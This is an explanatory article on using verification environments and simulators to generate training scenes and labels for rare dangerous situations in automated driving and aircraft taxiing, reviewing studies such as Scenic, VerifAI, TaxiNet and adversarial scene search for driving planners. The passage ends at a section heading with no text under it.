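# Using verification environments to create training data and labels for rare dangerous situations

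## Verification environments and the proposal to train with them

A verification environment is software for testing another system, called the system under test. It contains a scenario generator, which produces test situations; one or more checkers, which determine whether the system's output or behaviour is acceptable; and a coverage record, which counts the kinds of situation tried so far. Chip designers devised the method, and developers of self-driving cars have since adopted it. In 2016 Yoav Hollander, a verification engineer, proposed using verification environments to produce training examples as well as tests. Many systems now learn their behaviour from recorded examples, which include very few dangerous situations, and a verification environment can generate such situations in quantity. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from automated driving.

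### Why recorded data contain so little danger

Supervised learning is the usual way to build a system from examples. A developer pairs each input with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. In a character-recognition exercise from Synopsys (2016), a maker of chip-design software, the input is a picture of 20 by 25 pixels, given to the model as a list of 500 numbers, and the label is the character in the picture. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. A training algorithm changes them step by step to lower the average error over the examples, and the developer then tests the model on a separate set of examples. For the planner of a self-driving car, the part that chooses the path and speed, the input might be camera images and the car's recent motion. The label is usually the path the recorded car then took.

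Rare dangers barely affect that average. Suppose that three examples in ten thousand show a dangerous situation. A model that gets only those three wrong has an error rate of 0.03%, so correcting them would hardly improve its score. A test set from the same recordings would also contain few dangerous examples, so the test score will not reveal the problem either. Foretellix's *machine learning verification and explainable ai* (2016), a post on Hollander's blog, gives near-accidents and a goat on the road as examples of cases that learning algorithms handle badly because training sets contain so few of them.

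*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) states that safety-critical interactions account for less than 0.03% of real-world driving time. It cites *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset paper from the self-driving company Waymo, where the figure is the share of miles classed as "long-tail" driving. *WOD-E2E* started from driving logs that covered 6,391,012 miles. An automatic search using hand-written rules and a language model picked out 6,888 of those miles, about 0.1%, as long-tail. Human reviewers then kept roughly 30% of what the search had found, which leaves about 0.032% of the miles, slightly more than 0.03%.

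So the original figure is a share of miles rather than time, and the two can differ a good deal because a car that creeps past a road closure spends many minutes on very little distance. The figure also covers unusual driving in general, not just dangerous driving. The Waymo categories include aggressive cut-ins and cyclists who lose control, but also detours around construction, freeway merges and pulling over for an ambulance. Situations close to a collision are presumably rarer. On the other hand, the count omits anything the automatic search missed. The figure seems best read as an order of magnitude, a few miles in ten thousand, for a broad class of odd situations in one company's logs.

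Collecting more recordings is slow. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a dataset of long-tail driving that took two years to collect, beginning in late 2023. It contains one thousand scenarios of nine seconds each, or two and a half hours in total, half of it for training. That total includes night driving, overtaking and lane changes, which the paper counts as long-tail. Seyam and colleagues note that staging real dangers at scale is not a workable alternative, for reasons of safety, cost and law.

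### How a verification environment works

Chip engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. Their worst bugs appear only when several unlikely things happen together, and a chip can have thousands of settings. Even a thousand on-off settings allow 2^1000 combinations, too many to test. The standard solution is to generate tests at random within constraints that keep the inputs legal and steer them towards the areas engineers most want to test. The random choices produce combinations that no engineer would have thought to write down. *Constraint-Based Random Stimuli Generation for Hardware Verification* (Naveh, Rimon et al., 2007) describes IBM's generator of this kind, which was used in developing numerous PowerPC processors and the core processors for Microsoft's Xbox. The generator also stored testing knowledge that IBM's laboratories could reuse from one processor design to the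 next.

Hollander, who created a programming language called e for writing such tests, calls the full method coverage-driven verification. Foretellix's *Dynamic verification in one picture* (2017) illustrates it with a router chip, which accepts packets of data and forwards them to the right destinations. The generator invents the neighbouring machines, the forwarding table and the stream of packets. The checker watches what comes out and applies rules such as "every packet that goes in must come out". The coverage record notes which packet types, which sizes and which kinds of collision between packets have occurred. (Hollander's own diagram puts the checker and the coverage record together in one box, the "monitor".)

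Engineers use coverage to decide what to test next. They define properties of a situation and the combinations that matter, and each combination is called a bucket. Foretellix's *Machine Learning for Coverage Maximization* (2016) distinguishes this functional coverage from code coverage, which records the lines of the program that have run. After a batch of random tests, the engineer looks at the empty buckets, called holes, works out what kind of input would fill them, and writes new constraints. This work is slow and requires expensive engineers, and according to Hollander, attempts to automate it had not been very successful by 2017. A full bucket shows only that the situation arose, and the checker determines whether the system handled it properly.

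Unlike testing, formal verification proves mathematically that a design has some stated property for every input that the assumptions allow. A router that has passed a million random tests may fail the next one. In one form of formal verification, bounded model checking, a solver takes a small block of a chip and either computes an input sequence that reaches a given state or shows that the state is unreachable. Testing is still useful for training because it produces many concrete situations, each with a verdict, whereas a proof that a design is correct contains no examples to learn from.

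The same scheme applies to cars, but every part of it is harder. The generator has to produce roads, traffic and pedestrians. In *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) sort the methods into those that replay or imitate recorded traffic, those that search for situations in which a particular driving system does badly, and those that build situations from expert rules. Checking is often probabilistic, since even a good driver will sometimes fail to avoid a crash. Learned systems are also opaque. Foretellix's *Using Machine Learning to verify Machine Learning?* (2016) points out that an engineer can record which situations such a system has faced but not which internal states it has passed through, because nobody knows what those states mean.

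### A braking rule

A single rule from driving is enough to show the parts at work. A car approaches a stationary obstacle on a flat road at speed v. During the reaction time t it covers a distance vt. After that the brakes have to remove the kinetic energy ½mv². The friction force is μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s², so braking takes a further v²/(2μg). The stopping distance is therefore

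d = vt + v²/(2μg)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 s and μ = 0.8, the car travels 20 m before braking and 25.5 m while braking, so its stopping distance d is 45.5 m. If the gap to the obstacle is shorter than d, the rule requires braking, and the checker fails a car that is not braking. With a gap of 40 m, a car at 20 m/s must brake, but a car at 10 m/s does not have to, because its stopping distance is 16.4 m.

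The generator draws speeds, gaps and road surfaces. The coverage record counts, for example, the runs with a speed between 15 and 20 m/s and a gap under 30 m. Measures of this type are common, and Ding and colleagues list stopping distance among the standard measures of risk, along with time-to-collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A gap of 45.5 m closing at 20 m/s gives a time-to-collision of 2.3 s.

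The rule uses only the speed, the gap and the friction, so it can label a training case before the car has done anything. For example, it labels the case at 40 m "brake". But it doesn't cover steering around the obstacle, the lorry close behind, or a car that brakes too early, with 100 m to spare. It also gives wrong labels if the value of μ is wrong.

### Hollander's proposal

Hollander first suggested training with the test software in one bullet point of the Foretellix post about the goat, where he called the idea "somewhat-oddball". He expanded on it in October 2016, in Foretellix's *Misc stuff*. The generator supplies the inputs for training. The checker "may" supply the answers for supervised learning, or else a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a score instead of a correct answer. The coverage record shows whether training has included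 all the scenarios and settings it should.

A checker in chip testing judges an output that already exists, but a supervised label has to be the answer itself. For example, the rule that every packet must come out is enough to fail a router that drops one, but not to work out which port the packet should have left by. The braking rule can both check an output and supply a label because the same comparison gives both results, but many useful checks can't do this. A reward is easier to get from a checker, since a pass can count as +1 and a failure as −1 without further computation.

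Hollander gave several reasons for optimism. The supply of examples is practically unlimited and can include dangers that the recordings lack. An environment for testing a whole car can also train one of its components. Any improvement engineers make for testing also benefits training without extra work.

His main reason, though, was modularity. A verification environment can have a weather module that adds rain, snow or fog to every existing scenario, whereas a learned system may have no separable part that deals with weather. A team responsible for driving in India could keep its material (traffic on the left, far less orderly) in a separate module, which others could inspect and the team could combine with the ordinary scenarios. He acknowledged that this assumes the environment is good at combining modules. Modularity also organises only what the system has been trained on. What the system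 has learned stays as opaque as before, and in the earlier Foretellix post Hollander had warned that adding a failed case and its correct output to the training set may fix some manifestations of a bug and leave the rest.

He also named three risks. Realistic artificial inputs are hard to make, especially when a car has several sensors, because a synthetic lidar (laser-ranging) stream has to match the synthetic video moment by moment. His workaround was to superimpose people or animals on recordings. A system may also learn quirks of the simulator. If all the dangerous examples are synthetic and the graphics software makes the sky too evenly blue, the system could learn to be careful only under skies of that blue. Partly for this reason, he advised mixing synthetic with real data. Finally, he noted in a single sentence that using the same environment for both training and testing may carry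 some risks.

He had little evidence for the idea. The closest was work at the University of Michigan, where researchers had trained a vehicle detector on scenes from the computer game *Grand Theft Auto*. Hollander found the results encouraging but acknowledged that, unlike his proposal, the work used no verification environment, did not seem to allow control of everything in the scene, and dealt only with images. A day or so later he added a note on a DeepMind paper which mentioned that training on synthetic data often fails because simulated scenes do not look like real ones. He has since acquired a commercial interest in the question. According to Foretellix's *The Physical AI Toolchain*, his company sells tools that use synthetic data both to train driving systems and to validate them.

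### The case in five premises

Hollander did not set his proposal out as a formal argument, but it comes apart into five claims, and it needs all of them:

1. Real data lack the danger, or hold too little of it to learn from.
2. The generator can produce the danger.
3. The environment can supply right answers for the situations it generates.
4. What the system learns from those situations carries over to reality.
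5. Errors in the environment do not outweigh the gain.

The shortage in real data is the best supported of these, even after the corrections to the 0.03% figure. Some evidence also shows where the shortage does harm. Seyam and colleagues examined every collision of a planner called DiffusionDrive in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test in which the planner's actions change the situation it faces next. In 95.9% of the collisions, the system had detected the other vehicle beforehand but did not respond properly. We would expect this from a planner trained on very few examples of evasive manoeuvres, though a flaw in the planner's design could produce the same pattern.

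Generating dangerous situations has become much easier since 2016. The same group renders a six-camera video clip of a traffic conflict in about 1.4 hours of computing on one graphics processor. *CriticalScenes* (2026) starts from recorded scenes, as Hollander suggested, and inserts a threatening vehicle; 979 of 1,060 attempts produced a physically feasible threat. The range of situations is still limited, since each scene from Seyam and colleagues has one hostile vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. There is also a limit in principle. Hollander doubted that software could come up unprompted with a kind of danger that had no label in the original training data, and Foretellix gave the example of an approaching tsunami.

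The proposal was vaguest about right answers, and a generated danger may be worth little without a good one. Seyam and colleagues trained planners on fifty scenes in which another vehicle came close but the label was still the recorded path, which was not a response to that vehicle and only happened to miss it. DiffusionDrive collided in 38.8% of cases after this training, against 37.5% before. With fifty scenes aimed at its own weaknesses, each labelled with a computed escape path, the rate fell to 19.2%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the two sets also differ in the choice of danger. A second planner, SparseDrive, did improve with the poorly labelled scenes, and its collision rate fell from 28.0% to 19.1%.

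These results are only partial evidence that the learning carries over to reality. NeuroNCAP produces its images by a different method from the training scenes, so the planner's improvement cannot come merely from quirks of one renderer. But NeuroNCAP is also a simulator, and neither study tested the planner in a real car. *CriticalScenes* also cut SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP, from 52.7% to 28.2%, and found that the gain varied with the planner. SparseDrive's starting collision rate on NeuroNCAP is 52.7% in this paper but 28.0% in the other, so the sizes of the two improvements are hard to compare.

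The remaining issue is errors in the environment. Hollander listed unrealistic inputs as a risk but did not mention incorrect checkers. A reader named Gil had raised the issue a month earlier, in a comment on the Foretellix post about verifying learned systems, when he asked how anyone verifies the test bench. In testing, when the checker rejects a right answer, an engineer loses some time to the false alarm and then corrects the checker. In training, there may be no engineer to catch the error. The model then learns from the wrong label, and a test that relies on the same checker will mark the resulting behaviour as correct.

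## When the generator already knows the right label

Hollander left open where the right answers would come from. One class of tasks has an easy solution. A program that draws a picture of a road has to choose where each car goes before drawing it, and it can save those positions. The saved positions are a label by construction, so nobody has to judge what is in the picture.

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) treats the image generator as a function γ that turns the settings of a scene, m, into an image, x = γ(m). The settings include the background, the number of cars and their positions. A second, much simpler calculation turns the same settings into the label y, so a person doesn't have to work out y by looking at x, as they would with recorded data.

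The calculation is often simple geometry. Suppose the label is a bounding box, the smallest rectangle that encloses the car in the image. A car of width W at distance Z appears fW/Z pixels wide, where f is a constant of the camera. If f is 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide is 90 pixels wide at 20 m and 45 pixels wide at 40 m.

Full simulators can provide more detailed labels than boxes alone. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (Shenoy, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes data recorded from CARLA, an open driving simulator. Each frame came with two- and three-dimensional boxes, plus the distance and object type of every pixel. The simulated lidar produced about 22,000 individually labeled points per sweep at 15 sweeps a second, or about 330,000 points a second.

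Labels by construction suit any task that amounts to describing the scene: whether there is a car, where it is, how far away it is. They can also cover what another vehicle does next, if the program scripts it. One of the scenarios from Shenoy and colleagues has a badly parked car that pulls out once the test car comes within a set distance. (A real driver might do something else, so the label is only right for the simulation.)

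The settings can include the gap, the speed and the friction, but not what the system under test should do. The label "brake" comes from a rule that somebody wrote, which takes those settings as inputs. The simulator can record what its own car did, but that is a good label only if the software in control drove well.

### Describing scenes in Scenic

Choosing every setting at random doesn't produce useful pictures. Twelve cars placed at random would face sideways or overlap, as Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019), in *Scenic*, point out. Their solution is Scenic, a programming language in which a short program describes a whole family of scenes. A minimal example, leaving out the line that loads the map and the car models, might be:

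```
ego = Car
other = Car offset by (-5, 5) @ (15, 30)
require (distance from ego to other) > 20
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera, at a random point on the road, facing along it. The second creates another car 15 to 30 m ahead and up to 5 m to either side, with every position in that range equally likely. The third is a hard constraint.

To produce a scene, the software draws a value for each random property and then checks the constraints. By default, each object must lie inside the map, not overlap another object and be visible from the camera car. If any constraint fails, the software discards the whole scene and draws again, a method known as rejection sampling. A simulator renders an image of each scene that passes, and the scene's object positions, headings and sizes provide the label.

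If R is the event that a scene meets all the constraints, throwing away the scenes that fail gives each remaining scene s probability P(s)/P(R). The remaining scenes therefore keep their relative odds. Each usable scene takes 1/P(R) draws on average. The distance constraint above rejects about a third of draws. Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable scenarios they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds.

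A developer can also make a constraint soft, so that the software enforces it only with a chosen probability. A constraint enforced with probability 0.9 will hold in at least 90% of scenes. This approach resembles the constrained random generators used in chip testing, but adds convenient terms for geometry and explicit control over how often things happen. *Scenic*, the extended version of the paper (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), added scenes that change over time.

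### Overlapping cars and one misread picture

Fremont and colleagues rendered Scenic scenes in the game *Grand Theft Auto V* and trained squeezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the cars that it finds.

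The first training experiment concerned cars that partly hide one another. The baseline was *Driving in the Matrix*, a set of screenshots taken during random driving in *Grand Theft Auto*. This is apparently the same University of Michigan work that Hollander had found encouraging. After training on 5,000 of these images, the detector had a precision of 72.9% on similar images but only 62.8% on images of overlapping cars.

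Fremont and colleagues then wrote a short Scenic program that puts one car 4 to 10 m behind another and far enough to the side to be partly visible. They replaced 5% of the 5,000 training images with images from this program. Precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and recall rose from 65.7% to 67.3%. On the ordinary images, precision hardly changed, at 73.1%, and recall went from 37.1% to 37.0%.

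The paper calls the improvement dramatic, which seems too strong. The figures are averages over eight training runs, with a spread of 6.1 points either way on the first precision figure and 3.2 on the second. The gain in recall is smaller than the spread. The result is clearer for average precision, which combines precision and recall and rose from 61.7 to 65.8, with spreads of 2.2 and 1.2.

In a second version of the experiment, Scenic generated both kinds of image, and the baseline images showed two freely placed cars. Replacing 10% of them with images of overlapping cars raised recall on overlapping cars from 82.1% to 86.9%, and replacing 30% raised it to 90.1%. Performance on the ordinary two-car images did not fall.

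The other training experiment began with an error by a detector trained on 4,000 Scenic images, which reported three cars in a picture of one car seen from behind at a slight angle. Fremont and colleagues reproduced the scene as a program, then varied some features while keeping the rest fixed, with 150 images for each variation. When only the car's model and colour changed, precision was 80.3%, so the error seemed to depend on that particular car. When only the background changed, precision was 50.5%, so the background was not the main cause. Further variations showed that the detector did badly with cars close to the camera and seen at a shallow angle, and that the car's model mattered little at close range.

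They replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with pictures of close cars of any model. On a general test set of 400 images, precision rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. A narrower replacement set, restricted to close cars at a shallow angle, raised precision only to 84.0%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the one misread picture reduced precision to 78.7%, but this method was at a disadvantage because hundreds of altered copies of one picture contain little new information. The comparison between the two Scenic sets is more useful, and it favours finding the general cause of a failure over reproducing the failure closely.

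### Collecting failures automatically

In the repair of the misread picture, people did the diagnosis. Dreossi and colleagues had already automated much of this work. Their generator pastes pictures of 36 car models onto photographs of 35 roads, with fourteen settings per image. For each road, a person marks where a car can stand and how large it should look at the near and far edges of that area, and the program works out the sizes in between. The procedure runs as follows:

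1. Draw a set of settings, and produce the image and its label.
2. Run the detector on the image.
3. Compare the detector's boxes with the label. If precision or recall on that image is below 0.75, the image is a counterexample.
4. Save the image, and enter its properties in an error table, with one row per counterexample and columns for things like car model, type of road and brightness.
5. Look for patterns in the table, and use them to choose the next settings.
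6. Once there are enough counterexamples, add them to the training set with their labels and retrain.

The checker in step 3 only has to compare the output with the label. Every counterexample therefore arrives with its right answer attached.

The original detector, trained on 1,500 images, scored about 98% on both precision and recall in an ordinary test. Dreossi and colleagues still found 1,500 counterexamples with each of several sampling methods. They added half of each set to the training data and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, they also tried ordinary augmentation by cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original images. The table gives results on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all the methods.

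| Addition to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 counterexamples, settings drawn at random | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 counterexamples, settings spread evenly (Halton sequence) | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 750 counterexamples, settings drawn near earlier failures (cross-entropy sampling) | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 250 images chosen with the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

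Counterexamples gave precision about seven to ten points higher than ordinary augmentation. Recall was usually higher too, although the set drawn near earlier failures did worse. The first row is unfairly low because the test consists of images that the original detector got wrong. A bigger problem is that the study did not include a comparison with 750 fresh images from the same generator, added without selecting for failures. Ordinary augmentation only alters old pictures, so some of the advantage may come simply from having new scenes.

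Adding images guided by the error table worked as well as adding three times as many random counterexamples. The table also helped find failures, with 10,000 guided draws producing 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 from purely random draws. But the Halton sequence, which spreads the settings evenly and uses no feedback, produced 287, so most of this gain over random sampling was available without an error table.

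The table is less useful for explaining failures, because it contains only failures. Without knowing how often a combination of features appeared among the successes, we can't tell whether it is unusually difficult or just common in the generator's output. For example, Dreossi and colleagues concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads, because a forest road, a white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera appeared together 13 times in one set of 500 counterexamples. They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures vary most. When they explain the method, they treat a large value for a feature in that direction as a sign that the detector fails regardless of the feature, but when they report their results, they take it to mean that the detector is sensitive to the feature.

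Repeating the whole procedure made failures harder to find. The first round of counterexamples took about 6 hours to generate, the second 14 and the third 26, and the group abandoned the fourth after more than 50. They regard this as informal evidence that the detector became more reliable. The evidence applies only to scenes that this generator can make, since the training images, counterexamples and test images all came from it.

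### An aircraft that taxis by camera

The same Berkeley group then combined Scenic, the search for failures and the error table in a toolkit called VerifAI (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). They added a checker for the whole vehicle's behaviour, because rules for a vision component alone are so hard to write down. In one simulation, they used the search and found that a network failed to detect traffic cones when the car behind them was orange. The test car changed lanes too late and crashed.

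*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it from an image taken by a camera on the right wing. A handwritten controller converts these two numbers into a steering command. The generator sets the aircraft's position and angle on the runway, so the correct values of both numbers are available for every training image. An environment for testing a complete vehicle could therefore also train one of its components, as Hollander had suggested.

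Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Since many runs started up to 8 m away, Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. A Scenic program varied the starting position, time of day, cloud and rain. In more than 4,000 closed-loop runs in a flight simulator, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

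Plotting the results against each setting revealed several causes. The aircraft did badly in the early morning, and also about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. Its performance was erratic on clear afternoons. The group suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which crosses the image in the afternoon, and the problem went away when they switched off shadows in the simulator.

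They also reran the failed cases with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused all the failures. TaxiNet is an especially favourable case for labels by construction because the engineers had already written the part that decides what to do, and it worked well whenever it received the right position.

Retraining on the same number of new images from the general Scenic program raised the success rate to 82%. With settings spread evenly, the rate rose to 83%, and the aircraft left the runway in only 0.6% of runs. A third version, with extra images from the start of the runway and around the crossing, reached 86%. It did better near the crossing but worse than the other two along the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that failing 14% of the time is far from good enough for a safety-critical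 system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

The study also compared adding general images with adding images of the network's failures, a comparison that the work on car detectors lacked. The group took the network that succeeded 82% of the time, added 20% more images, and continued training. General images from the same program raised the success rate to 85%. Images concentrated on the network's failures left it at 82%, and images of the runway crossing alone reduced it to 73%. These results come from one system and one round of training, but they suggest that counterexamples are not always the best images to add.

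### OmniSCS: rare objects in edited recordings

These studies, all from 2018 to 2020, used pasted cut-outs or simulator graphics. More recent generators start from recordings of real roads. *OmniSCS* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) uses Gaussian splatting to turn a recorded drive into a three-dimensional model made of many small coloured blobs. It keeps the background and each vehicle separate. A matrix containing a rotation and a shift places each vehicle in the scene, so changing the matrix moves the vehicle.

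To make a training scene, a developer first looks for an object that the detector missed, such as an excavator or an oddly shaped lorry. The developer crops images of it from the recording, and a generative model uses them to build a complete 3D object, including the sides the camera didn't capture. This object can then replace any vehicle in any reconstructed scene and follow that vehicle's path. The developer can also change its pose, for example by turning it upside down. The same matrix determines where the object appears in the image and where its box belongs, so an object that nobody annotated in the original recording gets a box in every new scene.

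This is a stronger guarantee than some generators offer. A diffusion model can produce a street scene from a requested layout of cars, but it may not follow the request exactly, so a label taken from the request may not match the picture.

Dong and colleagues tested their scenes on UniAD, a system that detects objects and plans a path. They made training data from eight scenes in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and trained UniAD further on that data. They report a 5.3% gain in mean average precision, a standard detection score, counting a detection as correct if it was within 2 m of the object. In a separate comparison, the score was 0.778 with the rare objects in the training data and 0.677 without them. Data from other generators sometimes made detection worse, which suggests that a correct label does not make up for a poor image.

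The evidence on planning is much weaker. Dong and colleagues report that UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.0145 to 0.0131, a 9.7% reduction. The collision rates they report for the various training sets are all close to whole multiples of 0.00145, which would fit 9, 10, 12, 13 and 14 collisions in about 690 cases. If the rates came from those counts, the improvement is a single collision. They also do not explain which path they trained UniAD to follow after another vehicle moved into its way. The matrix gives that vehicle's position, but not a suitable response to it. Their method also largely leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, whose bodies change shape as they move.

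### A pedestrian behind a van

Hidden pedestrians raise another difficulty, even for plain detection. Suppose the generator places a pedestrian behind a parked van, so that neither she nor her shadow shows in the image. The label "pedestrian present" correctly describes the scene. But the same scene without her produces an identical image with the label "no pedestrian", so no model can tell from the image which label is correct.

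A model trained on both will learn an average. Let q be the share of training scenes with this image that contain a hidden pedestrian, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to one. With the usual training penalty, the average cost is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. If the generator hides a pedestrian behind half of its vans, the model will learn to report a 50% chance of one. If the real frequency is one van in a thousand, that is 500 times too high. The model has learned how often the generator hides people, which has no necessary connection with real streets.

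The right label depends on what the model's output is for. An object detector should report what is visible in the image, so if a van completely hides a pedestrian, the label should be "no pedestrian". The generator can count the pixels that belong to her and delete her box if there are none. Even a label generated this way depends on a written definition, because somebody has to decide what to do when only one shoe is visible. The planner must also treat "no pedestrian" as meaning that nobody is visible, not that the space behind the van is empty.

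A model with a different input or task may need a different label. If the input is a video in which the pedestrian walked behind the van two seconds earlier, "pedestrian present" is reasonable, because the evidence is in the input. A developer could also train a model to mark the area hidden by the van as a place where somebody might be. That label is the same whether or not the pedestrian is there, so identical images don't get conflicting labels.

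Existing tools do not settle this automatically. By default, Scenic requires every object to be visible, to ensure that each one affects the image. However, Fremont and colleagues define visibility only by distance and viewing angle, so a pedestrian hidden behind a van would count as visible. In the overlapping-car experiment, the sideways shift kept the second car partly in view. The image generator built by Dreossi and colleagues has its own checks that the cars are visible.

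Searching for failures makes a bad label definition more harmful. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 random scenes contain a wholly hidden pedestrian labelled "present", and that the detector fails on 1% of the other 9,900. If it misses all the hidden pedestrians, the search will collect 199 counterexamples, and 100 of them will have labels that can't be inferred from the image. A sampler that looks for more scenes like the earlier failures will then produce more hidden pedestrians.

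Sometimes it is better to give the system a different input. Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to simulate variations on a real crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden a self-driving car and a turning car from each other until just before they collided. In the simulation, the intersection sent the self-driving car a warning about the turning car. The researchers varied the starting positions to work out how early the warning had to arrive.

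## When the right response has to be computed

A planner has to produce a path, so its training label is also a path, rather than a box marking another car's position. In *CriticalScenes*, for example, each path is a list of six positions covering the next three seconds. The label is usually the path the recorded car drove, but that path may run into a vehicle that a generator has added, in which case the developer needs a new label.

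*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) showed that detecting another vehicle does little on its own to prevent a collision. The test rebuilds 14 recorded drives and adds a vehicle that the test car will hit in about four seconds unless it brakes or steers. The added vehicle is stationary in the lane, oncoming or crossing from the side. The driving model UniAD detected it in 83% to 98% of cases at distances of 5 to 25 m, but the paths its network planned led to a collision in 88.6% of runs. The paper's supplement describes planned paths that tend to pass straight through the other car.

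They also tried a simple rule on the same detections, which was to brake if anything was less than two seconds ahead in a corridor 4 m wide. Collisions with stationary vehicles fell from 87.8% to 9.6%. But every frontal and side run ended in a crash under this rule, so braking for whatever is in front is not sufficient either.

Seyam's group and *CriticalScenes* compute the right response with a solver, a program that searches for a safe path using the exact position of every object, including where the other car will be a few seconds later. The planner then trains on camera images, with the solver's path as the label. The solver needs this information only during training. But as with the pedestrian behind the van, if the solver swerves before anything in the images suggests that the other car will pull out, the planner cannot learn the response from its input.

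### Finding attacks without rendering them

Seyam and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, wanted dangerous scenes that target the weaknesses of one planner. They search by gradient descent. At each step, they calculate how a small change in the attacking car's steering would affect the danger, then adjust the steering to bring the cars closer together. But the planner takes video as input, so each step would require rendering a six-camera clip, which takes 1.4 hours of computing, and then calculating how every pixel depends on the steering.

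They avoid this with a stand-in for the planner, which they call a surrogate. The planner has a perception part, which turns images into a set of numbers c, and a planning head, which turns c into a path τ. The surrogate uses an exact copy of the planning head. In place of the perception part it has a small network, the adapter A. The adapter's input is the true layout of the scene, b: the position and past motion of each vehicle, the lanes, the test car's own motion and the navigation instruction. The surrogate's path is

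π̂(b) = head(A(b))

To train the adapter, the group ran the real planner on nuScenes recordings and saved its c and τ. They then minimised

‖A(b) − c‖² + 0.1 ‖π̂(b) − τ‖²

The first term makes the adapter's output resemble that of the real perception part, and the second makes the final paths agree. Training changes only the adapter, which has 0.83 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as either planner. The method assumes that the planner perceives the scene roughly correctly. This fits the earlier finding that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8%.

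The surrogate is a rough copy. On ordinary nuScenes samples, its path differed from the real SparseDrive's by 0.620 m on average, slightly more than SparseDrive's path differed from the recorded one. When the surrogate predicted a collision, the real SparseDrive also collided in 60% of cases and the real DiffusionDrive in 67%, compared with fewer than 2% of samples overall. The surrogate missed more than 40% of the real planners' collisions. This seems acceptable for finding training scenes, since a missed weakness only makes the set less complete. The unmodified SparseDrive hit its attacker in 32 of the 50 finished scenes, and DiffusionDrive did so in 26 of 50. Many of the attacks were therefore near misses, though the label can still teach the planner to leave more room.

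An attack is a list of accelerations and steering angles, one pair for each time step. A simple model of how cars move turns the list into a path. The search favours attacks that approach the surrogate's planned path and reach the meeting point when the test car does. It penalises leaving the road, hitting other vehicles and making implausibly sharp movements. The surrogate replans several times along the way, so the search allows for the test car's likely reaction.

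A search like this tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Seyam and colleagues therefore use MAP-Elites, a method that sorts solutions into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their grid has five ranges for the time gap at contact and five for the angle of approach, and the best attack in a cell is the one that comes closest to the test car. At the end, they keep only the closest attack from each recorded scene, so the grid widens the search within a scene but does not ensure variety across the fifty scenes. The attacks kept for DiffusionDrive are mostly cut-ins, with almost no head-on threats. Those for SparseDrive also include head-on approaches and cars that brake in front. The group attributes the narrower set to a real weakness in DiffusionDrive, since the same search produced a wider spread for SparseDrive.

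The search took about 30 hours of GPU time per planner, and rendering the fifty chosen scenes took another 70. The paper estimates that searching with the real planner and rendering every candidate would have taken roughly 4,300 hours.

### Solving for an escape

The solver takes the attacker's path as fixed and looks for the path that keeps the test car as far from it as possible. The test car's path must also stay on the road, avoid other vehicles, be physically drivable and still lead towards the route's goal. The search again uses a grid, this time from braking to accelerating and from left to right, so it returns several different escape paths for each scene. The one with the most clearance becomes the label. The search does not use the planner, so the planner's systematic errors cannot affect the label.

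Some attacks leave the test car no good path. Seyam and colleagues give the car one second to react, and reject the scene if no path after that keeps it at least 4 m from the attacker. This removed 15% of the attacks. Without the filter, the label for such a scene would be whichever bad path the solver rated highest.

The 4 m margin also removes some crashes that a driver could avoid. With the figures used earlier for the braking rule, a car at 10 m/s needs 16.4 m to stop. If the attacker has stopped 18 m ahead and there is no room to steer around it, the car can stop with 1.6 m to spare, but the solver would reject the scene.

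Even in a crash that nobody can avoid, hitting the other car more slowly is better. NeuroNCAP reflects this by giving 5 points for avoiding the collision and otherwise

4 × max(0, 1 − v_i/v_r)

where v_i is the impact speed and v_r is the impact speed if the test car does nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points. A training set without unavoidable crashes contains no direct examples of this kind of damage limitation. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, also left out unavoidable collisions when they collected driving behaviour from crash videos. But they counted braking as a safe response when it only made the collision less severe.

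### The effect of fifty scenes

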